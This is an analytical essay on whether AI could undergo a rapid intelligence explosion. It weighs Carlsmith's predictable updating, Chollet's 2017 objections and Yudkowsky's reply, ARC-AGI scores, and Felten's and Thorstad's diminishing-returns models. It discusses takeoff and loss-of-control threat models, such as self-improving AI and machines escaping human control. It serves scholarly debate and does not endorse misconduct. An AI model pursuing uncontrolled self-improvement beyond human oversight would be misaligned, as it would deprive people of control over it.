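Joe Carlsmith, who worked on AI risk for Open Philanthropy, had accepted the argument for years without feeling that the danger was real. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith (2023) describes a mistake this caused. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%. These figures implied a risk of only about 8% if such systems existed. But when he imagined facing machines that outdid people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would justify. He soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

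Carlsmith's rule is that people should account now for evidence they already expect to see. Suppose you think a future model has an 80% chance of being alarmingly clever, and you would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it were and 10% if it weren't. Your estimate today should be 42% (80% of 50% plus 20% of 10%). If your gut feeling today is 10%, either that feeling or one of the other figures is wrong.

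As the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics illustrated, consistency also limits how much people can expect to change their minds. A probability should have at most a one-in-*x* chance of rising *x*-fold. Suppose a sceptic gives AI catastrophe less than 0.1% because no leading scientific journal has published the case for it. If there is a 10% chance of such a paper, and it would move the sceptic to 2%, the estimate should already be at least 0.2%. Likewise, a pessimist who is 99.99% sure of disaster must think there is at most a 1% chance that their estimate will ever fall to 99%.

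Some predictable changes of mind are harmless. Carlsmith describes a boat on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. Any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign along the river will tell them. If they pass that place and see no sign, the risk rises to 10%, as they expected it probably would. Similarly, a sceptic who thinks advanced AI is likely but a catastrophe is unlikely can expect to become slightly more worried for a while.

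People also shouldn't always trust feelings they expect to have. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will seem more likely once they are on board, but they shouldn't think it more likely now. Similarly, after reading enough books like Velikovsky's, Alexander could predict that the next one would convince him, but that was no reason to believe it in advance. So it matters whether what would change your mind is evidence or only something that affects you strongly. Seeing a very capable machine would be real evidence that such machines can exist, but weaker evidence that they will improve themselves quickly or kill people.

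Carlsmith's rule is a useful check on Moore's move. Moore had no reason to expect that he would stop believing he had hands. A sceptic who finds a takeoff incredible can imagine the AI systems they already expect to exist in ten years and ask whether a takeoff would still seem incredible then. One sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's second study did something similar during a call and multiplied a forecast by ten.

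The rule is hard to apply to very small probabilities. Carlsmith imagines someone being pressed for the chance that the next president will be a potato. If they say one in 10<sup>50</sup> and then one in 10<sup>40</sup>, they have badly broken the rule without having learned or done anything interesting. Making one's feelings match one's beliefs can also be hard on a person. *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level* is a reply to Carlsmith from someone who came to accept both AI risk and their own death on a gut level at about the same time.

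### What failing to find a flaw is worth

Some invented figures show how much these positions differ. Suppose a reader gives a takeoff a 1% probability before hearing the argument for it. If a takeoff is coming, the reader has an 80% chance of finding no flaw in the argument. The chance isn't 100% because people sometimes see flaws that aren't there and sometimes argue badly for true conclusions. If no takeoff is coming, the chance is 20%.

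If there were 10,000 arguments like this, 100 would have true conclusions, and the reader would find no flaw in 80 of them. The other 9,900 would have false conclusions, and the reader would find no flaw in 1,980 of them. So about 4% of the arguments that the reader can't fault (80 of 2,060) would have true conclusions. Failing to refute the argument roughly quadruples the probability that its conclusion is true, from 1%, but a takeoff still seems very unlikely.

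The 20% figure assumes that the reader encounters a fair sample of arguments. In practice people pass on the ones that persuade. Suppose they are six times as likely to pass on an argument if its flaws are hard to see. Of every 100 arguments for false conclusions, the 20 with no visible flaw then count as 120 against the other 80, so the reader will find no flaw in 60% of those that arrive. With this figure, the probability of a takeoff rises from 1% to only about 1.3%. (The same selection would also raise the 80% figure, to 96%, but the answer would still be only 1.6%.)

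| Probability before hearing the argument | No flaw found if true | No flaw found if false | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 20% | 4% |
| 1% | 80% | 60% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| 10% | 80% | 60% | 13% |

Two people can therefore read the same argument, both fail to refute it, and reasonably end up at 1.3% and 31%. They disagree about the starting probability and how good they are at detecting flaws, and rereading the argument won't settle that. A reader who starts at 1% can reach even odds only if fewer than one in 120 arguments for false conclusions would fool them. Few people could claim that accuracy on long arguments about the future of technology.

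The starting probability depends on what one compares a takeoff with. Cegłowski compares it with a cult's prophecy, while Gray cites four earlier transformations identified by Robin Hanson (the evolution of animal minds, the evolution of humans, agriculture and industry). A prophecy about a UFO might deserve a starting probability of one in a million, and failing to refute it would raise that to only four in a million, so the ordinary calculation is enough to dismiss it. An AI takeoff deserves a much higher starting probability, partly for reasons Cegłowski accepts, since he agrees that minds are physical and that far more intelligent ones may be possible. Someone who starts at 1% because the idea resembles a religion can't later lower the figure for the same reason.

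A person's ability to detect flaws is easier to measure. One could give people a mix of sound and subtly flawed arguments from an unfamiliar field and count how many of the flawed ones they accept. Changing one's mind with every rebuttal, as Alexander did with Velikovsky, is a warning sign that is easy to notice without a test.

None of these probabilities is small enough to ignore if a takeoff could kill everyone. Cegłowski complains that believers multiply enormous numbers by tiny probabilities, and some do. Yampolskiy, for example, argues that even the tiniest chance of superintelligence, multiplied by the infinite value of the universe, counts against scepticism. By this reasoning, people would also have to obey the visitors in robes if the visitors promised or threatened enough. But a risk of 1% or 4% can justify precautions without assuming that anything has infinite value.

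### Religion, science fiction and salaries

Alexander also suggests asking why an absurd idea came to your attention. You can dismiss the possibility that a random number between one and a million will be 282,058, because nothing suggested that number. Neom deserves more thought because a government planned to spend $500 billion on it. To dismiss it, you have to explain why a government would do that, and Alexander thinks a megalomaniac king and frightened advisers are explanation enough. He admits that he usually hates this kind of psychological argument. Takeoff sceptics and believers similarly have to explain why so many capable people disagree with them.

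Cegłowski explains the belief as a religion for atheists, fed by bad science fiction. His remedy is better science fiction, especially by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem. Gray responds by quoting a 1959 Lem novel in which a character predicts that rival military computers will demand to be made ever larger, and that people will gradually lose control over them.

Yampolskiy instead offers explanations for why people are sceptical. He says some sceptics are not experts, such as web developers, for whom he cites Cegłowski. Others are experts in the wrong field, have not read the literature, or belong to organisations of professional sceptics. He compares AI researchers and companies, who have money and careers at stake, to the tobacco companies that denied the dangers of smoking. He adds that people are prone to optimism and may resist the idea of superior machines because it hurts their self-esteem.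 He names several of Cegłowski's objections but calls them too weak to be worth describing. In a longer survey, Vemir Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy sort sceptics' objections by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes that the objections are mistaken.

Yampolskiy also writes that a sharp person can hardly study the best literature on AI risk and remain unconvinced. If remaining unconvinced showed that someone wasn't sharp, no sceptic could count as evidence against his claim. The Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics studied the subject at length and barely changed their views. To his credit, Yampolskiy discloses a bias, since safety researchers benefit when their field grows.

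Either explanation matters only if it predicts something that would be less likely if people were simply responding to evidence. If belief in a takeoff works like a religion, believers should stay confident when predictions fail, and good news should not reassure them. The record is mixed, but mostly against Cegłowski. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's concerned participants lowered their forecasts when governments began to take the risk seriously. The AI researchers who changed their minds after the 2009 panel were responding mainly to progress in their own field. The resemblance to religion is also weak evidence, because a true prediction of machines far more capable than people would resemble religion too. Gray observes that medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and that one has to look at the results to tell them apart.

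The academics whom Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed were more sceptical than the company researchers. This counts against Yampolskiy's comparison with tobacco, because if money explains scepticism, people whose income depends on AI should doubt the argument most. But company researchers can also have a financial motive for belief, and an explanation that fits both doubt and belief can't help anyone choose between them.

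Even a successful explanation would matter mainly to readers who had relied on how many people believe or disbelieve in a takeoff, since those who had checked the premises would have little reason to change their minds.

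## François Chollet's 2017 essay: an AI engineer's objection and the reply

A year after Cegłowski's talk, François Chollet, an AI engineer then at Google, made some of the same objections in more detail. He had created Keras, a software library for building neural networks. His essay "The implausibility of intelligence explosion" appeared in late 2017, though early responses call it "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", a much stronger claim. Chollet knew the technology well but was outside the group that had spent years on the takeoff argument.

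Yudkowsky responded that December in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, which goes through the essay passage by passage. Chollet had complained on Twitter that his critics offered only insults and "braindead arguments", and wondered whether this confirmed his view or only reflected who argues online. Yudkowsky thought Chollet deserved better critics. In the reply, he examines whether Chollet's arguments are valid and doesn't try to show that an intelligence explosion is likely.

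### Whether intelligence can be general

Chollet first claims that all intelligence is specialised. Octopuses and humans are each good at being what they are, and a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Children who grow up without human company never acquire language. Chollet concludes that improving a brain alone cannot make a mind arbitrarily intelligent, just as speeding up a factory's conveyor belt doesn't increase its output.

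Chollet's mathematical support is the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. For example, if every possible sequence of coin flips is equally likely, then even after 1,000 heads in a row, another head is exactly as likely as a tail, so no way of predicting the next flip is better than guessing.

Yudkowsky replies that the real world is far more orderly than this, and that in an orderly world some methods work on many more problems than others. One example is Laplace's rule of succession, which starts with no idea how biased a coin is. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives this probability that the next flip will be heads:

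(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

Laplace's rule gives heads a 50% chance before any flips, and 147/202, or 73%, after 146 heads in 200 flips. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance does slightly better on a coin with exactly that bias, but badly on most others, to which Laplace's rule soon adapts. A person is more general still, because they can notice a repeating pattern of one head and two tails, while Laplace's rule would settle on a one-in-three chance of heads for every flip. Yudkowsky's most general example is Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that can learn any pattern a computer program could generate but is impossible to run in practice.

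The theorem is compatible with a takeoff, because it rules out a mind that does well in every conceivable universe, while a takeoff needs only machines that do better than people in this one. A contributor to the forum discussion *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* made the same point, arguing that superintelligent machines would be as helpless as people in a purely random universe, but that this hardly matters.

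The octopus example raises the factual question of how much experience a mind needs before it can handle something new. Yudkowsky points out that people learn to fly aeroplanes even though their brains didn't evolve for it. He also cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days without studying any human games and became far better than any person. That is good evidence that machines can sometimes do without centuries of accumulated human knowledge. But Go has exact rules, and a program can practise by playing itself over and over, which isn't possible with clinical trials. Yudkowsky saw no sharp line between learning Go and learning to do science, and no one has proved whether there is one.

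### Whether civilisation does most of the thinking

Chollet's second claim is that a mind's surroundings limit what it can achieve. He argues that if brainpower were decisive, people with exceptional IQs would solve the biggest unsolved problems and take over the world. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have known one language of perhaps 5,000 words and no writing. Most of what we call human intelligence, he says, is in books, computers and other people. He concludes that civilisation as a whole will build superhuman AI, and that no single AI will be able to build a better one by itself.

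Yudkowsky answers that people are too alike for the argument about IQ to work. Suppose a new mental ability required ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only about one person in 1,000 would have all ten, too few for natural selection to favour any of the genes because of that ability. The whole species therefore tends to share complex abilities, and even the mathematician John von Neumann had much the same kind of brain as everyone else. Using him to set a limit on machines is like concluding from the cleverest chimpanzee that no human could reach the Moon. Yudkowsky is right that differences among people can't set such a limit, but they also don't show how much a mind outside the human range could do.

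Chollet and Yudkowsky largely talk past each other about civilisation. Yudkowsky imagines an AI system that outdoes all of humanity at designing AI, and recalls that the chess champion Garry Kasparov once beat thousands of people who had coordinated their moves online. Chollet imagines AI systems contributing to a shared effort. But suppose a company runs a million AI researchers that read each other's results and together design their successors. Chollet could call this civilisation improving its tools, while Yudkowsky could call it an intelligence explosion. A takeoff depends on how fast the group improves, and Yudkowsky himself writes that it matters little whether there are a hundred agents or one.

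Whether faster thinking would greatly speed up AI research depends on what is holding the research back. Chollet wrote that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster but had the same computers, progress might be 50 times faster. This guess already allows for serious bottlenecks, and it depends heavily on how much of their time researchers spend waiting for experiments. Thinking 1,000 times faster would speed up their work about 48-fold if waiting takes up 2% of their time now, but less than fivefold if it takes up 20%.

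Later evidence counts against Chollet's stronger statement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR estimated AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. If adding artificial researchers can nearly double the pace, a shortage of thinking must have been a significant bottleneck, even if other bottlenecks would soon limit progress too.

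### Whether self-improving systems progress in a straight line

The third claim bears most directly on premise 3, the step from AI+ to AI++. Chollet argues that self-improving systems are everywhere and that none of them explode. Better factory robots help make better factory robots, and investors can reinvest their earnings. His main example is science, where discoveries provide tools for further discoveries. Yet he thinks physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950.

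He gives several reasons. As knowledge grows, researchers must study for longer and their fields become narrower. Systems with more capable parts are also harder to coordinate. In an interview excerpted in AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, he agreed that people can speed up any problem-solving process, but said improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck.

Chollet went too far when he wrote that no complex real-world system grows by a constant multiple in each period. Yudkowsky correctly replies that world GDP refutes this. But steady exponential growth is not an explosion, since an economy that grows by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. Chollet doesn't need progress to be linear, only to stay too slow for AI++ to arrive soon after AI+, and the GDP figures are compatible with that.

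Yudkowsky also objects that a nuclear chain reaction is a feedback loop, and that slow loops elsewhere are no reason to expect a slow one in AI. This is fair, but it also means that a feedback loop alone is not enough to make a takeoff fast, so someone who expects a fast one needs evidence about the loop in AI specifically.

Yudkowsky broadly accepts Chollet's claim that science's recent progress has been linear, but he blames human bureaucracies and the need for every newborn to learn everything from scratch, whereas a machine can copy what another machine knows. If he is right, machines doing research could escape the slowdown. But if discoveries are getting harder to make, machines will face the same problem. Ed Felten, a computer scientist, and Thorstad develop this objection from diminishing returns mathematically. Neither Chollet's essay nor Yudkowsky's reply has the measurements needed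 to tell these explanations apart.

### Chollet's tests of learning

Chollet went on to build tests of how well AI systems cope with unfamiliar problems. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that researchers needed a definition of intelligence that would let them compare AI systems with each other and with people. He defined intelligence, roughly, as how efficiently a system turns experience into new skills. The ARC tests grew out of this work. In ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, each puzzle shows a few coloured grids changing according to a hidden rule, which the solver has to apply to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of simple games with no instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. People without special training can solve the puzzles and the games.

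ARC-AGI-2 remained difficult for AI models for about a year and a half. Chollet and colleagues reported in May 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model scored 3%. Alberto noted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that a general-purpose model was scoring above 90% by July 2026. The later figures come from Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

| ARC-AGI-2 | System | Test setup | Score |
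|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI o3 | General-purpose model | 3% |
| November 2025 | Best competition entry | Private puzzles, $0.20 of computing per puzzle | 24% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | General-purpose model | Over 90% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | General-purpose model | 95.8% |
| December 2026 | Fields Model (competition winner) | Private puzzles, no internet access | 91.25% |

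Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the test setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two setups. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other uses a "provider adapter", which preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. One explanation for the difference in scores is that a model's parameters stay frozen after training, as Chollet's own textbook, Deep Learning with Python, points out in *Future of AI*. Anything the model learns about a new game therefore has to be kept somewhere else, and much of it is lost if the setup discards the model's reasoning.

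| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Standard setup | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April) | 0.43% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (reported December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (reported December) | 81.2% | |

The Fable figure comes from Faisal, while Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives 79%. The two GPT-6 Astra scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort, but with both at the maximum level, they still differ widely, at 62.7% and 98.6%.

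Astra's near-perfect result came only partly from the test setup (or "harness"), despite the headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. With similar settings two months earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 38.3%, and the standard score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% over the same period, so the models had also improved a great deal. Chollet takes a sensible position in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rejects setups built for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to every customer, provided companies report the settings and the cost.

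### What the scores say about the essay

In 2017 Chollet described AI systems as "hyper specialized in extremely narrow tasks", such as playing Go. That is no longer true, though it was then. The models that do well on ARC-AGI-3 also write software and prove theorems, and nobody built them to play its games. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra worked out each game's mechanics as a set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track them. It needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

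The competition results are weaker evidence of generality, because teams can build systems for one kind of puzzle. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard after training from scratch. The games also rely on a few basic concepts that people share, so success at them doesn't show that a system could cope with every environment. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports ARC Prize's caution that ARC-AGI-3 is a limited test in closed environments and that a perfect score doesn't prove a machine has general intelligence. Large models also learn from a huge amount of human writing, which fits Chollet's second claim, that a mind depends on the culture around it.

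None of this addresses the third claim. ARC measures how well a finished model learns a game, not how much that model helps its makers build the next one or whether each round of help is bigger than the last. Scores rose from 0.43% to 99.9% in five months, but the two figures come from different setups, and rapid progress alone is only weak evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. ARC also can't measure further progress once models score 100%.

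Other developments in 2026 are more relevant. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had carried out the last stage of training for Luna, another model in the same family, by itself. Sol was the largest of the family's three models, so although an AI was building another AI, it wasn't building one better than itself. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI also judged GPT-6.2 Astra to be its first released model to meet its "High" threshold for self-improvement. Chollet's essay allowed for AI that helps to improve AI but denied that the process would run away, and a threshold for what one model can do doesn't measure whether it will.

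### A later argument about limits

Chollet has since made a different argument, in a post that Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. Chollet writes that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", and compares improving it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly round, further improvement hardly matters. Towell understands him to mean that people are already close to the limit and can get most of a machine's advantages in speed and memory from tools such as computers and notebooks.

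Chollet's 2017 essay denied that general intelligence exists. His later argument requires some general standard of intelligence, because a ball can't be called nearly round without a standard of perfect roundness. Towell takes the standard to be Solomonoff induction, the ideal Yudkowsky had used against the essay. On this reading, Chollet has moved closer to Yudkowsky's view of what intelligence is but still expects little from increasing it.

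Towell objects that a notebook can store 500 variables but can't help anyone think about them all at once. Predicting a protein's shape requires accounting for thousands of interacting parts, and people failed at it for decades, even with supercomputers, before the AI system AlphaFold succeeded. The ARC-AGI-3 results raise another difficulty. ASCII.jp reports that GPT-6 Astra used 51.7% fewer moves than people on average, so human players were not close to the limit on these games. The comparison isn't a clean measure of learning efficiency, because Astra had far more training than any person could have.

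Even if people are close to the limit, a takeoff doesn't require machines that learn much more from each example than people do. Chalmers's argument applies to any capacity that amplifies itself, and a machine that learned no more efficiently than a good human researcher could still run as thousands of fast copies. How much those copies would achieve depends on the bottlenecks in Chollet's third claim, which don't depend on how close people are to the limit.

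## Ed Felten and David Thorstad: the objection from diminishing returns

Chollet claimed that self-improving systems tend to progress linearly, but he gave no formula. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, supplied one in January 2018, a few weeks after Chollet's essay. In 2024 David Thorstad published the longest philosophical version of the same objection. Both accept that better AI could help build better AI, but they doubt that each improvement would help enough to cause an explosion.

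### How much each improvement helps with the next

Suppose *A* is the ability of the best AI system, and that it improves at a rate equal to *A* raised to some power *k*:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*<sup>*k*</sup>

A system that is twice as able improves twice as fast if *k* is 1, four times as fast if *k* is 2, and only about 1.4 times as fast if *k* is 0.5. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that economists often use this kind of law for feedback in AI research. In the table, ability and its rate of improvement both start at 1.

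| Rate of improvement | Ability at time 10 | Ability at time 100 |
|---|---|---|
| *A*² (*k* = 2) | Infinite from time 1 | |
| *A* (*k* = 1) | About 22,000 | About 2.7 × 10<sup>43</sup> |
| √*A* (*k* = 0.5) | 36 | 2,601 |
| 1 + log *A* (Felten's suggestion) | 35 | About 620 |
| 1 (*k* = 0, no feedback) | 11 | 101 |

When *k* is 0.5, better AI always speeds up the building of better AI, and ability never stops growing. But doubling ability from 1 to 2 takes 0.8 units of time, and doubling it from 100 to 200 takes 8.3. The doubling time stays the same only when *k* is 1 and shrinks only when *k* is greater than 1. Good's argument shows a feedback loop but gives no reason to expect any particular value of *k*.

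### Felten's chess graph

Felten set out his doubts in four posts for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. In the first, *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, he wrote that virtually nothing in nature or human life grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, a takeoff specialist, answered in the comments that the world's population once grew by 0.001% a year, then by 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. This thousandfold rise in the growth rate is hard to reconcile with Felten's claim, even if it happened in a few jumps between steady rates, as some people believe.

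The second CITP post has a better argument. Players' Elo ratings measure their skill at chess, and someone with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the points. The ratings of the best chess programs rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and algorithms both improved exponentially. Felten asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess, so that exponential gains in a machine's intelligence brought only linear gains in its skill as a designer. The rate of improvement would then follow the logarithm of intelligence. At time *T*, intelligence would be roughly *T* log *T*, which is barely faster than linear. (The version in the table uses natural logarithms and adds 1 so that it starts at the same speed as the others.)

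Readers objected that the straight line depended on the rating system. In CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten conceded that one can turn any linear measure into an exponential one, and that an exponential version of Elo would predict game results equally well. He preferred Elo because chess officials had chosen it to classify human players long before anyone argued about AI. Ord considers the odds of winning more fundamental, since Elo is their logarithm, but thinks it unclear which description of progress is better. At 50 points a year, which Felten gives as the historical rate, a program's odds against a fixed opponent improve by a third every year and about 5,600-fold in 30 years. Neither measure shows how much a better designer speeds up the next design.

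Felten also assumed, without defending it, that a designer with a given level of skill adds a fixed amount of intelligence each year. But people usually describe progress in computing in percentages, and Felten puts the growth of computing power at 60% a year. If the designer's skill determined the percentage gain, ability would grow at a rate of *A*(1 + log *A*) and reach about 190 million by time 3. Ord examines a very similar law and finds that it grows faster than every exponential without ever becoming infinite. So chess-like returns are compatible with either almost linear growth or an explosion.

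Felten's last argument concerns tasks such as recognising images, where performance is naturally measured by the error rate. In CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, he points out that AI adds nothing to such a task until it makes fewer mistakes than people, and that most of the possible benefit then arrives quickly. If people are wrong 5% of the time and a right answer is worth £1 more than a wrong one, AI can never add more than 5p per answer. One reader asked whether a sudden step that put people permanently behind would itself be a singularity. Felten's model fits image recognition better than research, which has no fixed list of right answers. He acknowledged that doing one task better might also help with others.

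### Thorstad's five reasons

Thorstad, who teaches philosophy at Vanderbilt University, defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow, that this growth will accelerate for a sustained period, and that it will continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and humanity's fate depends on them.

This is a more demanding claim than premise 3, which requires only that AI++ follow AI+ within decades. As Thorstad notes, intelligence that doubled every two years would grow a thousandfold in twenty. That could satisfy Chalmers's premise even though the percentage growth rate would stay constant. Thorstad's reasons therefore threaten premise 3 only if they also count against steady exponential growth, as he intends them to.

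The first reason is that such a strong claim deserves a low starting probability. The second is that ideas get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easiest fish first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation), but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. The productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's Law, the doubling of chip capacity every two years, continued only because companies put far more money and people into the research. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem rather than from who works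 on it.

His third reason is bottlenecks. If a tenth of a program's running time can't be reduced, eliminating the rest makes the program only ten times faster. Better hardware also requires mines, factories and power stations, which take time to build. His fourth reason is physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them more tightly makes chips overheat.

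The fifth reason generalises Felten's chess graph. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites a survey of five fields (chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and modelling oil reservoirs) in which exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. A 33-million-fold increase is about 25 doublings, so on this pattern 50 years of hardware progress would have produced about 25 equal gains in performance.

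Thorstad's second and fifth reasons may partly overlap. If performance rose slowly because the remaining improvements were harder to find, the evidence should count only once. Thorstad considers this possibility and replies that it would only move the problem elsewhere for believers. That is true, but the overlap would still leave him with fewer separate reasons.

Thorstad asked believers to name a measure of intelligence that had grown exponentially, and wrote that nobody had yet supplied a plausible one. METR's time horizon is now an obvious candidate, since it has doubled every four to seven months. Ord cautions that it resembles the average time between a machine's mistakes. It could become infinite once a system stopped making mistakes on one kind of task, even if the system lacked other abilities, so the time horizon only partly meets Thorstad's challenge.

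### The evidence from Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad then asks whether the best-known defences of an intelligence explosion overcome these doubts. Chalmers's proportionality thesis has to hold over many generations of machines, but he supports it with just one example. He says that Alan Turing was a somewhat better designer than the average person, and that what he designed was enormously better than anything the average person could. Thorstad objects that this example comes from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design computers, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably cleverer than he was but did not invent one.

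Bostrom gives more detail. He divides design effort, adjusted for its quality, by "recalcitrance", meaning how much effort each unit of improvement takes:

Rate of improvement = effort ÷ recalcitrance

If effort is proportional to the machine's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, *k* is 1. In Bostrom's explosive model, recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, so *k* is 2. To support this assumption, he supposes that systems have been doubling in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which he says would roughly match Moore's Law and improvements in software.

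Thorstad shows that the history of chips contradicts this. The effort needed for each doubling did not stay constant but eventually rose 18-fold. With this correction, Bostrom's example is evidence that recalcitrance rises. This is the most convincing part of Thorstad's paper, because anyone can check it and it removes the historical support for *k* = 2.

Bostrom also lists five ways in which progress might stay easy. Thorstad finds three of them plausible but too modest to cause an explosion: refining a computer copy of a brain, training on more text, and using better hardware. He says the other two, a single brilliant software insight and a shift to more general reasoning, merely restate the hope that an explosion will happen. Thorstad has shown that Chalmers and Bostrom gave weak evidence, but he has not shown that *k* is below 1.

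### When the researchers are AI systems

The strongest reply accepts that ideas get harder to find. It starts from a law that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, in which progress depends on the number of researchers, *L*, as well as on the technology they already have. Leaving out a constant, the law is:

d*A*/d*t* = *L*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>1 − β</sup>

Here λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, any β above zero makes growth slower than exponential. But if the researchers are AI systems and *A* is how efficiently they run, doubling *A* doubles how many of them the same computers can run. Replacing *L* with *A* raises *A* to the power 1 + λ − β, so growth is explosive whenever λ is greater than β.

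If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, the effort of one human researcher gives *k* = 0.5 and an ability of 36 at time 10. AI researchers give *k* = 1.3, and ability becomes infinite at time 3.3. If β is 1 and λ is still 0.8, AI researchers give *k* = 0.8 and an ability of 243 at time 10. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so diminishing returns alone don't determine whether ability becomes infinite.

Thorstad's own example of computer chips illustrates this. An eighteen-fold increase in effort is just over four doublings. In the same 43 years, at one doubling every two years, chip capacity doubled about 21 times, so each doubling of effort bought about five doublings of capacity. In Jones's law, this means that λ was about five times β. If twice the capacity had provided twice as many researchers, chip research would have been far above the threshold for an explosion, despite the fall in its productivity.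 (This ignores the money and factories that chips also need.)

Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum made the general point to Thorstad's defenders under Harris's summary of the paper. One wrote that standard growth models predict explosive growth if AI can do most useful work and the number of AIs can grow with output, even with strong diminishing returns. The reply was that Thorstad had not called diminishing returns decisive, only one of five reasons to demand a strong argument, and that the paper was about a technological singularity, not an economic one. That is a fair reading of Thorstad, who mentions that some believers' models include diminishing returns. But on that reading the objection is only a reason to ask for evidence, and the economists' models are an attempt to provide some.

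The reply assumes that twice as much computing does twice as much research, which Thorstad's fifth reason makes doubtful. He cites the pattern in chess programs, where each doubling of computing adds roughly the same number of points to a program's rating, rather than doubling it. But the extra computing could instead run a second copy of the program, and two copies of a researcher can try two ideas. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the singularity*, defend Good's idea against recent sceptics, and a forum discussion of their work addressed this question. Kirk-Giannini, a philosopher, imagined duplicating a talented engineer called Ava. Copies of Ava could retrain and develop new ideas, while a company that hired more people would have to settle for less able ones. A critic answered that a company staffed entirely by Avas would have all of Ava's blind spots.

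Both claims are plausible, for different numbers of copies. The critic accepted that a few copies would increase output roughly in proportion, and Kirk-Giannini did not explain why this would still be true of a million. In Jones's law, shared blind spots would lower λ, which would make an explosion harder to reach but wouldn't rule it out.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies the law to AI software, holding the number of computers and human researchers fixed. He separates gains in efficiency, which provide more AI researchers, from gains in capability, which let them do a larger share of the tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do eventually limit progress, which is Thorstad's bottleneck, while improving only capability spreads the same computers over more and more tasks. An explosion requires the returns on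 both to exceed 1, meaning that each doubling of cumulative research brings more than one doubling of efficiency and of capability.

Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but the range for efficiency runs from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. Even at 1.07, the explosion would accelerate slowly at first, since each doubling of cumulative research would eventually raise the growth rate by only about 5%. The model also leaves out the computing power researchers need to run experiments and train new systems, a bottleneck that could prevent an explosion even if both returns were above 1.

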